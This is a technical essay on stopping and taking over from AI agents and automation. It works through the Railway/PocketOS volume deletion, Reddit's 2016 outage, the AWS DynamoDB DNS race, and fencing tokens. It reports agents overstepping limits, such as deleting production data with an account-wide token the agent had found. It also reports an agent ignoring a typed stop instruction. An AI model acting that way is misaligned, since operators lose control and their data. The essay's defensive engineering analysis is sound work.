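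An approval prompt avoids this race because the action waits for an answer. Seeing `volumeDelete` would probably have made an attentive engineer hesitate, but the volume's identifier gave no hint that it belonged to production. The prompt must also block every action it appears to cover. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) examined approval pauses, cancellation and time limits in agent frameworks, the software developers use to build agents. It found that these controls did less than advertised in five frameworks with four different execution designs, so a single programming error can't explain the problem.

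### Turning nine seconds into 48 hours

After the incident, Railway extended the dashboard's 48-hour delay to deletions made through the API, and it also delayed the deletion of backups. People now have 48 hours to stop a deletion like PocketOS's, up from nine seconds, even if the agent is no safer than before.

Abdelwahab's earlier post, *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, explains how Railway delays deleting a volume. Railway marks the volume with the earliest time it can be deleted, then emails the administrators. A background process waits until someone cancels or the 48 hours run out. If someone cancels, the process clears the mark and restores the volume. Otherwise, it starts a second process that destroys the data. If the first process fails, it clears the mark and reports the error, leaving the data in place.

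Suppose an agent requests a deletion at 5 p.m. on Friday, and the deletion takes effect after 48 hours. An administrator who reads the email at 9 a.m. on Saturday still has 32 hours to investigate and cancel. If nobody reads it until Monday, the data is gone. Immediate deletion at least causes an outage that people notice. If a database keeps running while its deletion is pending, the email may be the only warning, so it should go to whoever is on call.

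The agent must not be able to skip the delay. In Abdelwahab's published code, a request without the delay setting deletes the volume at once, and a later signal can end the wait early. These exceptions are useful for people who want to remove something, but an agent that can use them can still delete a volume in nine seconds. A delay on deleting volumes also does not stop an agent from emptying the tables inside a database, because that agent never sends Railway a deletion request.

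Deletion delays can also confuse people. In August, the user meirelon reported in *Detached volumes can't be deleted* that Railway's deletion commands returned success but had no effect. Railway replied that the volume was still listed because its 48-hour delay had not ended. The user had thought the listing meant the deletion had failed, and kept repeating the command. A person taking over from an agent could instead see such a volume listed and assume it was safe. An inventory therefore needs to show scheduled deletions as well as existing resources.

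Crane instead asked for a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as an approval by text message. This would stop more deletions before they start, but the person has to judge correctly at that moment. Grigorev, for example, saw his agent's destroy command and accepted it. A delay gives people time to discover such a mistake.

### What each way of stopping an agent leaves running

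A person can try to stop an agent at four levels. The table shows what can continue even if the stop succeeds.

| Where the person intervenes | What stops | What can keep running |
|---|---|---|
| A message to the model | The agent's next steps, if it complies | The current command, and subagents that did not receive the message |
| The agent's process | Further steps from that process | Commands started separately, subagents elsewhere, and schedules that start the agent again |
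| The agent's credentials | New requests that use those credentials | Tokens that have not expired, and other credentials the agent has found |
| The provider's interface | The blocked operation, whoever requests it | The agent itself, and its work with other providers |

In all four cases, actions already under way can continue. If an engineer had killed Cursor one second after it sent the deletion request, the request would still have been valid and Railway would still have had it to carry out. Such a request may take effect after a person has started repairs.

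Sending the agent a message is the quickest way to try to stop it, but the least dependable. Crane cites a case from December 2025 in which a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING". The agent acknowledged the message and then ran more commands. Newer models may comply more often, but a team should test this on its own agents. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) describes a useful test in which an agent is asked to check a server's health and, after its first or second command, is told to halt. The agent counts as stopped only if it runs no further commands, even if it acknowledges the instruction.

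An agent can also be too obedient. *The Law of Stop* warns that an agent may obey a stop command without checking who sent it, so an outsider could halt a repair halfway through. It concludes that a stop must depend on controls the agent cannot alter, disable or bypass. Killing the process meets that condition better than sending a message, provided the agent cannot restart itself.

Revoking credentials can also stop a subagent on another machine if it depends on them. How quickly this works depends on the service. Some services check every token against a central record, so a revoked token fails at the next request. Others accept a signed token until its built-in expiry time. If an agent receives a 60-minute signed token at 10:00 and an engineer revokes its access at 10:05, the token may still work until 11:00. The engineer must either block the token at the service or wait 55 minutes before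 assuming the agent has lost access.

When an agent delegates work to subagents, operators have more tokens to find and revoke. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes that revoking one grant of authority should invalidate every credential derived from it, including those of subagents. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) addresses delegated and asynchronous work that is still running when its authority ends.

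But revoking every credential Crane had given the agent, and every credential derived from those, would still have left the PocketOS domain token working. An engineer who disabled Cursor's own login would probably not have known that the agent had this other token. Railway could have blocked the deletion whichever token the agent used, which makes the provider's interface the strongest place to stop a deletion. It is also where customers depend most on what someone else has built.

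### Why an agent needs its own identity

An agent that uses its operator's account inherits every mistake in that account's permissions. Kiro apparently used its operator's account at AWS. Amazon called the December incident "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue", but the two issues are hard to separate when the agent acts with the user's access.

An agent with its own identity can have fewer permissions than the engineer. The engineer can also disable it during a takeover without losing the access needed for repairs, and the logs show which changes came from the agent. Railway's API treated the PocketOS call like one from an ordinary deployment script. If the API could recognise agents by their identities, it could require a person to approve their deletions without requiring approval for trusted scripts.

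Tallam gives a precise rule for limiting such identities. When an engineer gives a task to an agent, which passes part of it to a subagent, the system keeps the whole chain on record. Each link has a set of permissions, and nobody can pass on a permission they do not have. The last agent in the chain may do only what every link allows:

effective permissions = engineer's permissions ∩ agent's permissions ∩ subagent's permissions

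The symbol ∩ means that a permission counts only if it is in every set. Suppose an engineer's role allows reading data, changing settings and, by mistake, deleting the environment. The engineer gives an agent the right to read data and change settings, and the agent gives a subagent the right to read data. The subagent can only read data, and neither agent can delete the environment, despite the error in the engineer's role. Permissions also expire, and a delegated permission can't outlast the one it came from, so if the engineer's right to change settings ends at noon, the agent's must end by then too.

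Tallam argues that many existing login systems can't apply this rule because they record only the last link in the chain. Tallam built and tested the part of the system that makes the decisions, and each decision took a few millionths of a second. The tests did not include a live agent, and Tallam argues for the design's safety properties but does not formally prove them.

The rule also depends on the agent using the identity it was given. The PocketOS agent found a company token that covered the whole account, so Railway would have had no chain to check. A separate identity therefore works only if the agent cannot reach anyone else's credentials. Railway now steers agents towards a connection that issues short-lived tokens, leaves none on the user's disk, and lets the user choose which projects the agent can reach.

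### Interrupting an agent before it acts

Tallam's design places one decision-making layer, the reasoning plane, above four layers that carry out its decisions: network, identity, endpoint (the machine or program on which the agent runs) and data. The reasoning plane can do more than allow or deny an action. It has six ways to interrupt the agent, which Tallam calls interruption primitives:

- Pause suspends the agent until a condition holds or an optional time limit runs out.
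- Escalate sends the decision to a person or another authority and waits for an answer.
- Narrow lets the agent continue with fewer permissions.
- Modify rewrites the proposed action before it takes effect.
- Defer holds an action until something else has happened, such as a security check, and reconsiders if a deadline passes first.
- Rollback returns the agent to an earlier checkpoint and runs compensating actions for changes it has already made.

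The system can intervene at seven points: when the agent forms a plan, retrieves information, chooses a tool, fills in the details of the call, commits the action, or receives the result, and when the system seals the record. The commit is the last point where the system can block the action without having to compensate for its effects.

At PocketOS, such a system could have escalated the plan to delete a volume, withheld the file containing the token, or paused the call until someone had looked up the volume. After the commit, rollback would have required a copy of the data from elsewhere. But the early checks are hard to build. Tallam acknowledges that most current agent software offers little access to the agent's plan, and that existing systems mostly check at the commit. Cursor sent its deletion as a command-line request, so a control that received only "run a command" would also have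 had to check the command's contents to detect the danger.

None of these six primitives gives a person the sole right to change the system, which a takeover requires, although Tallam argues that they cover every intervention a production system needs. They control only what the agent does next. Escalate, for example, sends a decision to a person and then returns the work to the agent. A team could approximate a takeover by pausing the agent indefinitely and removing all its permissions, but other automation with write access could still change the system. The time limit on a pause also needs care, because an agent that resumes after 30 minutes may start changing things while an engineer is still repairing them.

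ServiceNow, which sells software for managing companies' AI agents, also favours a range of responses. Its vice president Bhakti Pitre argues in *ServiceNow says AI agent kill switches need business context* (Anthony, 2026) that a kill switch should not be a simple on-off button. An agent that has stopped producing results may need only a pause and an investigation. Pitre would shut down an agent that is allowed to give 10% discounts if an attacker had tricked it into giving 100%. ServiceNow's software maps which business processes depend on an agent, so that the person deciding whether to stop it knows what else will stop.

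This is a vendor's case for its own product, but the point about dependencies is sound. It matters even more for infrastructure, because cutting off an agent that has deleted an environment and is halfway through rebuilding it may prolong the outage, whereas cutting off the discount agent ends the losses from new sales. Pitre's approach also needs time for someone to weigh the risk, so for deletions that finish in seconds, a team has to choose the response beforehand and build it into the permissions or the provider's delay.

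## The Reddit outage of 2016, where automation reversed a manual override

Stopping an agent does not stop other automation that can change the same system. On 11 August 2016, automation that did not involve AI took Reddit offline for about an hour and a half. Reddit's engineers had foreseen the danger and switched off the program that later caused the outage, but a second program switched it back on.

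### What happened at Reddit

A program called the autoscaler managed Reddit's application servers, which ran the website and its API, and its caching servers, which kept copies of data to reduce the load on the databases. The autoscaler could terminate servers by itself. It determined which servers were healthy by reading ZooKeeper, a service that stores small amounts of data that programs share, with copies on several machines.

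On August 11, 2016, Reddit's engineers were upgrading ZooKeeper. Its data would be incomplete during the upgrade, so they first turned off the autoscaler by changing its configuration by hand. Reddit's package management system kept the servers' software and settings as the company had declared them. According to BYU-SE's *Why Reddit was down on Aug 11*, an incident summary based on a post by Reddit's infrastructure lead, this system detected the manual change and reverted it. The autoscaler came back on, read the partly migrated data and terminated many application and caching servers in 16 seconds.

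The site was down for about 90 minutes while the engineers restored the servers. It then ran slowly for another 90 because the new caches had to fill. The Register also reported that normal service returned three hours after the outage began, but it named ZooKeeper as the system that Reddit had switched off. BYU-SE and O'Reilly's *Force Multiplier*, an extract from Michael Nygard's book *Release It!*, name the autoscaler. The autoscaler fits the events better, since turning ZooKeeper back on would not have terminated any servers by itself.

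Both programs did what Reddit had set them up to do. The engineers had turned the autoscaler off in the live system but left it on in the declared configuration. Closer monitoring would have done little to help, because sixteen seconds, though longer than the nine that PocketOS had, is very little time to notice the terminations, work out the cause and stop the autoscaler.

Nygard returns to the case in O'Reilly's *Governor*, where he writes that "Automation has no judgment." A governor limits how fast automation can act. If Reddit had capped its autoscaler at ten terminations a minute, for example, it would have lost two or three servers in those 16 seconds, and the engineers could have switched the autoscaler off again with most of the site still running.

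### How a reconciliation loop works

Reddit's package manager was running a reconciliation loop. Such loops are central to Kubernetes, a widely used open-source system that runs programs on a group of servers called a cluster. Kubernetes' *Controllers* compares them to a thermostat, which turns the heating on or off to bring a room closer to a set temperature. A loop repeats five steps.

1. Read the declared state, for example "this service has four copies".
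2. Read the live state of the running system.
3. Compare the two.
4. If they differ, change the live system to match the declaration.
5. Wait, then start again.

A reconciliation loop reverses a changed setting without any information about why it changed, just as a thermostat heats a room without any information about why it is cold. This makes loops very useful, because the same few steps repair an accidental deletion or a careless edit, and nobody has to list the possible faults in advance. For the same reason, loops also undo deliberate emergency fixes.

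Many teams keep the declared state in Git, which stores files and their earlier versions, and use a tool such as Argo CD or Flux to apply it to a Kubernetes cluster. Flux's *Frequently asked questions* describes the loop's interval as how often a team wants to undo manual changes.

Suppose the configuration in Git specifies four copies of a shop's checkout service. Each copy can handle 100 requests a second, and the loop runs every three minutes. A sale then pushes traffic to 1,000 requests a second.

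| Time | Event | Copies | Requests handled per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | The loop runs and finds no difference | 4 | 400 |
| 14:01 | An operator raises the count by hand | 12 | 1,000 |
| 14:03 | The loop restores the declared count | 4 | 400 |
| 14:04 | The operator raises the count again | 12 | 1,000 |
| 14:06 | The loop restores the declared count | 4 | 400 |

The override lasts at most three minutes, and a minute and a half on average if made at a random moment. New copies also take time to start, so if they need a minute, the first fix gives customers only one minute of normal service. The operator sees the errors stop and come back, which looks like an unstable service or a wrong diagnosis. An operator who doesn't know about the loop may abandon the correct fix and try something riskier.

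Real tools differ in how quickly they do this. According to Argo CD's *Automated Sync Policy*, the tool checks automatically at least every three minutes by default, but it corrects manual changes to the cluster only if the team has turned on self-healing. With self-healing on, it can undo a change after about five seconds. Flux checks at an interval the team sets, which ranges from five minutes to six hours in the project's published examples. A long interval leaves the fix in place longer but can mislead the operator, who might watch the service recover for half an hour, go back to bed and lose the eight extra copies at 3 a.m. The loop can also run early, because Flux applies a colleague's new commit (a saved change in Git) as soon as it detects it.

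### Making an override hold

Operators can keep a fix in place in several ways, but each still lets other people or programs change the service. The table shows how the main options would work for the operator who wants 12 copies. In the table, an autoscaler is a Kubernetes program that adds and removes copies as load changes, and a Kustomization is a set of files that Flux applies together.

| What the operator does | Does the count stay at 12? | What can still change it |
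|---|---|---|
| Pauses the rollout in Kubernetes | No | The loop, an autoscaler or another person |
| Turns off self-healing in Argo CD | Until a new commit triggers a sync | That commit, or an autoscaler |
| Turns off automated sync in Argo CD | Yes, if sync stays off | An autoscaler, or a person who starts a sync |
| Suspends the Kustomization in Flux | Yes, if it stays suspended | An autoscaler, or a person who applies an old file |
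| Has Flux ignore the number of copies | Yes | An autoscaler or another person |
| Changes the number to 12 in Git | Yes, once the tool applies it | An autoscaler between passes, or a later commit |

Pausing a rollout is the easiest of these to misunderstand. It holds back only the gradual replacement of old copies with a new version, though it can sound like a complete stop because, according to Kubernetes' *kubectl rollout pause*, controllers do not reconcile a paused resource. Kubernetes' guide to Deployments, the objects that keep a chosen number of copies running, shows that this number can still change during a pause. Pausing is therefore a good way to halt a bad release partway, but it won't protect the operator's 12 copies. When someone resumes the rollout, Kubernetes releases all the updates that built up during the pause.

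Even with self-healing turned off, Argo CD can remove a manual fix if the application draws its configuration from several sources, because a change in one of them can trigger a sync. For these applications, Argo CD's documentation suggests turning off automated sync altogether. Operators have to do that anyway to use Argo CD's rollback, which is unavailable while automated sync is on.

Suspending a Kustomization stops Flux from applying new commits and reverting manual changes, according to Flux's *Kustomization*. An operator can also label a single object so that Flux stops reconciling it but still manages the rest of the Kustomization. GitLab's *Incident Response*, a runbook for one of the company's internal platforms, tells engineers to suspend Flux before they patch a live cluster. It warns that other controllers stay active, including one that adjusts how much memory each copy gets.

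Since August, Flux can also leave a single field alone. Flux's *Selective drift correction with ignore rules* (2026) introduces rules that exempt, say, the number of copies while Flux keeps correcting the program's version and all its other settings. This keeps more of the normal protection than a suspension does. But once another controller has taken over an ignored field, Flux no longer applies changes to that field from Git, so a colleague who later commits a new number may wonder why nothing happens.

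Changing the declaration in Git is the most durable option, because the loop will then restore 12 copies on its next pass if something else drops the count to four. But a commit may need a review and automated checks, and the outage may have taken down the systems that run them. An operator in a hurry can suspend the loop, raise the count directly, commit the same number to Git and then resume the loop. Resuming it before the commit would return the service to four copies.

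### Finding every writer and suspending the outermost first

An autoscaler appears throughout the table because it works towards its own target regardless of what Flux or Argo CD does. Flux's August post describes the resulting conflict. Git declares two copies, an autoscaler raises the number to five under load, Flux puts it back to two, and the cycle repeats indefinitely.

The post also describes a serious incident on a small cluster managed by Flux and two autoscalers. The number of copies of the service set in Git was much higher than the first autoscaler's minimum. Each time Flux ran, it raised the service to the number in Git, which was more than the servers could hold. The second autoscaler, which managed the servers, added one to make room. The first autoscaler then cut the copies back to its minimum, and the second removed the idle server. None of the three programs was broken. Suspending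 either Flux or the first autoscaler would have ended the cycle, but someone looking only at the servers would have seen machines appear and vanish for no obvious reason.

An operator should therefore begin by listing everything that can write to the system, including other people, scheduled jobs and old tools that the team has mostly stopped using. A regular run of Chef, an earlier configuration program, contributed to a June 2016 outage at the analytics company Parse.ly, which, like Reddit's, involved ZooKeeper. The cloud provider may also write to the system. According to Flux's FAQ, every 30 minutes EKS, AWS's managed version of Kubernetes, reverts changes to the settings it manages, and Flux then changes them back.

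The list should also show which writers can change other writers. At Reddit, the package manager controlled the autoscaler's configuration, and the autoscaler controlled the servers. The engineers turned off the autoscaler but left the package manager running. It would have been safer to suspend the package manager, or declare the autoscaler off, before turning the autoscaler off by hand, and then to check that it stayed off before starting the upgrade.

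The same mistake is possible with current tools. Sylva, an open-source project that builds cloud software for telecoms companies, had an automated job for deleting clusters. The job began by suspending Flux's management of each installed package, so that Flux would not remove things while the job was running. But each package also belonged to an outer Kustomization. According to Sylva's *HelmReleases un-suspended during workload-cluster delete hooks*, the outer Kustomizations kept running and removed the suspensions, and the job failed while uninstalling the storage software. The job's log recorded that it was suspending each package, but by the end none was suspended.

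Argo CD can also reverse a manual override. Teams with many applications often generate them from a template called an ApplicationSet. If an operator turns off automated sync for one generated application, the ApplicationSet controller turns it back on to match the template. *Controlling if/when the ApplicationSet controller modifies Application resources* describes a rule that makes the controller ignore this setting, which teams should add in advance. Flux can also undo a manual suspension if the files in Git explicitly declare that the Kustomization is not suspended.

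The operator should check the setting again once every loop that is still active has had time to run, which could take half an hour on EKS. When Sylva's developers reproduced their fault, the package showed as suspended until the outer loop next ran, so an immediate check would have missed the problem. Triggering the active loops by hand is quicker, as long as the operator does it before making the fix. A pass already under way when the suspension arrived may also finish and overwrite an early edit.

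The outermost loop may also manage dozens of healthy services, which lose its protection while it is suspended. Flux can suspend every resource of one type in a namespace (a named section of a cluster) with a single command. That is reasonable for a few minutes when nobody knows which loop keeps removing the fix. Once the operator knows, suspending only that loop keeps the other services protected. Finding the right one under pressure can be slow. According to GitLab's *Suspend / Resume flux resource from the cluster UI*, operators often needed several commands to be sure they were suspending the right resource, which is one reason GitLab added the function to its web interface. Teams can avoid much of this delay by preparing the list of writers, with the command that stops each one, before an incident.

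### When nobody resumes the loop

Suppose the operator suspends Flux on Tuesday, raises the checkout service to 12 copies and forgets to resume Flux. The service works well, so nobody has a reason to check. On Wednesday a colleague merges a security fix. Git shows the new version, but the cluster keeps running the vulnerable one because Flux does not apply new commits to a suspended Kustomization. On Thursday someone mistypes a live setting, and the mistake stays, although Flux would normally correct it within the hour.

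The following Monday an engineer notices the suspension and resumes Flux at midday. Nearly a week of changes reaches the service at once, and the number of copies falls from 12 to four during the busiest part of the day. If checkout then fails, the cause could be the drop in copies or any of the waiting commits. The engineer who ended the suspension may not know about the sale that led to it.

GitLab's runbook includes the command for resuming Flux, but somebody has to remember to run it. A team is less likely to forget if it records who suspended the loop, why, and when to review it, and sends an alert if the suspension lasts longer than planned. An alert is safer than an automatic restart, which could undo a repair that is still in progress. Before resuming, the engineer can run `flux diff` to preview what Flux would change. In this example, it would show the drop to four copies. If the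 service still needed 12, the engineer could commit that number before resuming Flux.

### An AI agent as another writer

An AI agent that responds to the same alarms as the operator belongs on the list of systems that can change the infrastructure. No published incident appears to involve an agent undoing a person's emergency fix because it mistook the fix for a fault, but the risk can be inferred fairly directly from the older cases.

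Suppose the operator has suspended Flux and raised the checkout service to 12 copies, and traffic then dips for a few minutes. An agent investigating a cost alert finds 12 mostly idle copies where Git declares four, and it finds Flux suspended. Both look like faults. The agent could lower the number itself or resume Flux, which would also lower it. At Reddit, an agent responsible for keeping services healthy could have found the autoscaler stopped and restarted it, just as the package manager did.

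Agents are harder to plan for than loops, which restore a declared value by a known route and have documentation explaining how to suspend them. An agent might choose a different number each time, and might edit the cluster, commit to Git or lift a suspension. If the operator raises the count again, a loop will only set it back to four, but an agent may conclude that its repair failed and try something more drastic, which is close to the kind of outage Hochstein expects. An agent with enough access can also restart any loop the operator suspends. That makes it the outermost writer, so the operator should revoke its write access first.

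Unlike Reddit's package manager, an agent can read an explanation. A message in the incident channel such as "autoscaler off until 17:00 for the ZooKeeper upgrade" might well stop a capable agent from turning the autoscaler back on, and it would help human colleagues too. But the agent may not check the channel, or may decide the message is out of date. Withdrawing the agent's permissions does not depend on its judgement, and neither do fencing tokens, which let the target reject writes from a client whose authority has ended.

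An operator whose fix disappears should find out who or what removed it before trying again. Kubernetes records which program manages each field, but the program's name comes from the tool by default, so an agent and an engineer who both use the `kubectl` command line can appear under the same name. The agent therefore needs its own name in that record as well as its own account.

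## The AWS outage of October 2025, where automation left a state it could not repair

On the night of 19 October 2025, automation at AWS deleted the network addresses of DynamoDB, one of the company's main database services, in the Northern Virginia region and then could not put them back. Engineers restored them after two hours and 37 minutes, but services that depend on DynamoDB kept failing into the next afternoon.

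The automation in this outage followed rules its programmers had written, and no AI agent was involved. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* gives the sequence of events in Pacific time. Craig Howard, an engineer on the DynamoDB team, added detail in a talk at the company's re:Invent conference that December. Kazuya published a machine transcript of the talk in *AWS re:Invent 2025*.

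### The Planner and the three Enactors

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates the name of a service into numerical addresses that computers can connect to. A program that looks up DynamoDB receives the address of a load balancer, which passes requests to the servers behind it. DynamoDB has hundreds of load balancers in each region. AWS adds capacity and shifts traffic so often that it uses software to update the DNS records.

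One component, the Planner, checks the health and capacity of the load balancers and writes a plan. The plan is a text file that gives each load balancer a weight, which sets its share of the traffic. Other components, the Enactors, apply the plans in Route 53, AWS's DNS service. Each region has three Enactors in separate groups of data centres. All three do the same work, so updates continue if one fails.

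An Enactor builds a complete new set of records for each plan and then switches a pointer from the old set to the new one. Switching the pointer back undoes the change, so the system keeps recent plans and deletes only very old ones.

A lock prevents two Enactors from updating the same endpoint (a name that customers connect to) at once. The lock is a DNS record that contains the holder's name and an expiry time. Every update begins with an instruction to delete that record exactly as the Enactor last saw it. If the record has changed since, Route 53 rejects the whole update. Howard said the lock worked well and did not cause the outage.

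### How cleanup deleted the active plan

The cause was a race condition, a fault that appears only when simultaneous operations finish in an unlucky order. Before applying a plan, an Enactor checked once that the plan was newer than the one already in place. It then applied the plan to the endpoints one by one, retrying wherever another Enactor held the lock. This was normally fast enough that the check stayed valid.

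Howard used made-up plan numbers to explain what happened that night.

1. One Enactor checked that plan 110 was newer than the active plan and began applying it.
2. It failed to get a lock several times in a row, which was very unusual, and fell behind as it waited between attempts.
3. The Planner kept producing plans. Another Enactor applied plan 145 to every endpoint and started a cleanup of much older plans.
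4. The delayed Enactor finally got the lock for DynamoDB's main endpoint and replaced plan 145 with plan 110. Its check was long out of date.
5. The cleanup deleted plan 110 because of its age, although it was now the active plan.

From 11:48 PM, anyone who looked up DynamoDB's name received an answer with no error and no addresses.

AWS had expected an old plan to overwrite a newer one occasionally, and considered this harmless because the next plan would soon replace the old one. Even the deletion should have caused only a short outage, since the Enactors were constantly installing new plans. But every update also changed a rollback record, which pointed to the previously active plan, and Route 53 had to make both changes or neither. With the active plan gone, the rollback record had nothing to point to. The Enactors' code could not handle that, so every update from every Enactor failed.

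In *aws reinvent talk on their oct 25 incident* (2025), on the blog Surfing Complexity, Hochstein lists five mechanisms that contributed: several Enactors, the lock, the cleanup, the all-or-nothing updates and the rollback record. AWS had added each one to make the system more reliable or easier to understand. AWS later built a mathematical model of the system and found that small changes over the years had introduced the race, so a thorough review of the original design would not have found it.

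### Restoring DNS by hand

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11:48 PM | The address record for DynamoDB's main endpoint becomes empty |
| 12:38 AM | Engineers identify DynamoDB's DNS records as the source of the outage |
| 1:15 AM | Temporary fixes reconnect some internal services and repair important internal tools |
| 2:25 AM | Engineers finish restoring the DNS records |
| 2:40 AM | The last stored empty answers expire, and all customers can connect again |

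Engineers needed 50 minutes to locate the cause. One DynamoDB team received hundreds of alarms and spent 15 minutes finding the one that pointed directly to the problem. Howard warned that teams often respond to an outage by adding another alarm, which can make the next large outage harder to diagnose.

The plans' names also slowed the engineers down. AWS had identified each plan by a long random string, because only machines were supposed to read the names. If the plans had been numbered, an engineer who saw plan 110 active after plan 145 could have told at once that something was wrong, but random strings don't show which plan is older. An agent's changes need readable, ordered names for the same reason.

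AWS had practised for a stalled DNS system, but many of its repair tools worked through the Enactors. The engineers could have restored the records without those tools, but decided it would be faster to repair some of them first. An independent manual route would have avoided this extra step. However, when Howard discussed a separate fast lane for urgent DNS changes, he pointed out that a path nobody uses every day may not work in an emergency. A manual route doesn't get the constant testing that comes with everyday use, so a team that builds one has to practise with it, much as Grigorev now restores a backup every night.

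Many customers also could not sign in to AWS's web console until 1:25 AM, and none could open or update a support case through the support console or API until 2:40 AM. The support system had moved to another region as designed, but a component that supplied account information then returned invalid responses, which caused the support system to lock out legitimate users.

Hochstein praises the talk for discussing what made the response difficult. But he notes that its closing lessons leave out how to design systems so that people can diagnose the next large failure more easily.

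### The server-lease manager had no recovery procedure

Restoring DynamoDB did not restore EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual machines. EC2 uses a program called DropletWorkflow Manager to manage the physical servers that run those machines. The program holds a lease on each server, a claim that expires unless renewed, and checks in with each server every few minutes. Those checks needed DynamoDB, so leases slowly expired during the DNS outage.

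Virtual machines that were already running stayed healthy. But EC2 does not start new ones on a server without a lease, so customers who requested one received an "insufficient capacity" error even though the servers existed.

When DynamoDB came back at 2:25 AM, the manager tried to renew all the expired leases, but there were so many that its attempts timed out before they finished. The manager then entered what AWS calls "congestive collapse", in which it queued further attempts and those timed out too.

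A hypothetical example shows how a healthy program can get stuck this way. Suppose the manager can process 100 attempts a minute, each attempt expires after five minutes, and 5,000 servers need a lease at once. The first 500 attempts succeed, and the other 4,500 expire in the queue. If the manager still processes the expired attempts, it spends another 45 minutes on them, and the retries queued behind them expire too. If engineers instead empty the queue and admit 80 servers a minute, each attempt finishes on time and the remaining 4,500 servers get leases in under an hour.

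AWS had no established recovery procedure for this situation. Its engineers tried several measures, taking care not to cause further problems. At 4:14 AM they began limiting incoming work and restarting selected machines that ran the manager, which emptied the queues. By 5:28 AM every server in the region had a lease, but EC2 then rejected some requests for exceeding the limits. Engineers started relaxing the limits at 11:23 AM, and EC2 was back to normal at 1:50 PM.

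Another program started repairs that it could not finish. Redshift, AWS's data warehouse service, replaces the machines in a customer's cluster when their credentials expire. That night it began replacing machines while EC2 could not supply new ones. The half-finished replacements left clusters marked as "modifying" and unable to answer queries. Engineers stopped the backlog of replacements from growing at 6:45 AM, but AWS did not restore the last of these clusters until 4:05 AM on 21 October, more than 25 hours after DynamoDB had recovered. An agent that replaces servers could also leave replacements half-finished if it does not first confirm that new servers are available.

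### Taking over one decision in load balancing

Many of the new virtual machines that EC2 started after 5:28 AM had no working network connection at first, because the system that distributes network settings had its own backlog. AWS's Network Load Balancer service began using some of these machines before their connections worked. Its health checks alternated between failing and passing, even where the underlying equipment was healthy, so the service repeatedly removed capacity from DNS and then restored it.

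The constant changes overloaded the health-check system. The resulting delays triggered an automatic failover, which took capacity out of service in whole zones (separate groups of data centres within a region). Customers left with too little capacity saw connection errors.

AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 AM. At 9:36 AM, engineers disabled the automatic failover, which brought all available healthy capacity back and ended the errors. They switched it back on at 2:09 PM, 19 minutes after EC2 fully recovered.

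For those four and a half hours, people took over only the decision to withdraw capacity from a zone, while the load balancers went on distributing traffic automatically. This was sensible, because the faulty automatic withdrawals were causing the damage, and switching off load balancing altogether would have made things much worse. The drawback was that if a zone had really failed during that time, a person would presumably have had to notice and redirect the traffic. AWS also announced a limit on how much capacity one load balancer can remove during a failover, which is the kind of governor that Nygard recommended after Reddit's outage.

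### How AWS switched the DNS automation back on

According to Kazuya's transcript, AWS finished disabling the Planner and the Enactors worldwide at 5:38 AM on 20 October, just over three hours after engineers had restored DNS in Northern Virginia. By then they knew that a race condition had caused the outage, but not exactly how. Every region ran the same system, so any of them could have failed the same way while the automation was on.

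Switching the automation off was safe because the existing DNS records keep working without it, which Howard described as freezing the world in place. AWS might not have been able to add capacity to DynamoDB during the freeze, but it plans capacity weeks or months ahead. Losing the ability to make fast changes was a bigger risk. The automation can move traffic out of a zone that is partly broken but still healthy enough to pass DNS health checks. Without it, engineers would presumably have had to do this by hand.

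AWS restored the automation in stages. It had fixed the race condition and validated the fix by 22 October, deployed it to one region by 24 October, and deployed it to every region by 28 October, with the automation running again. InfoQ's *Race Condition in DynamoDB DNS System* still described the race condition as unfixed in November, apparently because it relied on AWS's original summary.

An ordinary test could run a million times without producing the order of events that triggers the race, so passing it was poor evidence that the fix worked. The engineers instead used their mathematical model to check every order of events the model allows. Amazon Q, the company's AI assistant, helped them write the model and compare it with the code that had been running that night. The comparison revealed differences that had led to the race, and the engineers repeated it after correcting the code.

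Amazon Q also needed supervision. When asked to analyse the logs, it pointed to a failure at 11:49:33 PM, but the outage had started the minute before, so it had found an effect, not the cause. Its answer still helped the engineers narrow their search. Some of the differences it found between the model and the code were simplifications the engineers had made on purpose. A validated model can still leave out something important about the real system, which is a good reason to start with one region.

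### When an old write arrives after a takeover

The delayed Enactor acted on an outdated check. The same thing can happen when an engineer takes over from an agent. The agent's worker, the process that carries out its commands, may be paused or waiting for the network at the time of the takeover. It can then resume and finish its write without any sign that its authority has ended.

A manual repair can even cause this. At AWS, the missing plan was blocking all the Enactors, so once engineers had installed a healthy plan, an Enactor that was still running could presumably have written again. Anyone repairing such a system should therefore disable the blocked workers before removing the block.

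Leases help determine which worker should do a job, but they don't prevent late writes. Jarmak (2026) explains in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that an expired lease lets a scheduler reassign the work but doesn't prove that the previous worker has stopped. Even antirez, who designed the Redlock lock and defended it against criticism, accepts that a lock no longer guarantees a single writer after it expires.

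A worker cannot solve this by checking its lease immediately before it writes. Kleppmann (2016), whose criticism of Redlock prompted that defence, explains that a program can pause at any point, including between the check and the write. Some programs stop for several minutes to reclaim unused memory, and somebody may suspend a process by accident. The request can also be late even if the program never pauses. Kleppmann cites an incident at GitHub in which the network delayed data for about 90 seconds. If a worker checks a valid lease at 14:00:00 and the lease expires at 14:00:30, a request that spends 90 seconds in the network arrives a minute after the lease has expired.

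The Enactors would have been safer if they had repeated their check for every endpoint, because that would have shortened the gap between the check and the write. The gap closes only if the system that receives the write does the check as part of the write.

The gap between reading a system's state and changing it may be especially long for AI agents, because they can spend minutes reasoning in between. Waiting for a person's approval makes the gap longer. If an agent proposes a change at 6 p.m. and an engineer approves it at 9 a.m. the next day, the approval is based on a description of the system that is 15 hours old.

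### Fencing tokens

A fencing token is a number that the target of a write can use to reject late requests. The service that grants write authority attaches a higher number to each new grant. The holder sends its number with every write, and the target rejects any write whose number is lower than the highest it has accepted.

Suppose an agent holds token 7 for an online shop's checkout service, which runs as 12 copies. Just before an engineer takes over, the agent decides to reduce them to four to save money.

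| Time | Event | Highest token at the target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | The agent sends "set copies to 4" with token 7, and the network delays the request | 7 | No change yet |
| 14:01 | The engineer takes over, receives token 8 and registers it with the target | 8 | The target stops accepting token 7 |
| 14:02 | The engineer sends "set copies to 16" with token 8 | 8 | Accepted |
| 14:03 | The agent's delayed request arrives with token 7 | 8 | Rejected |

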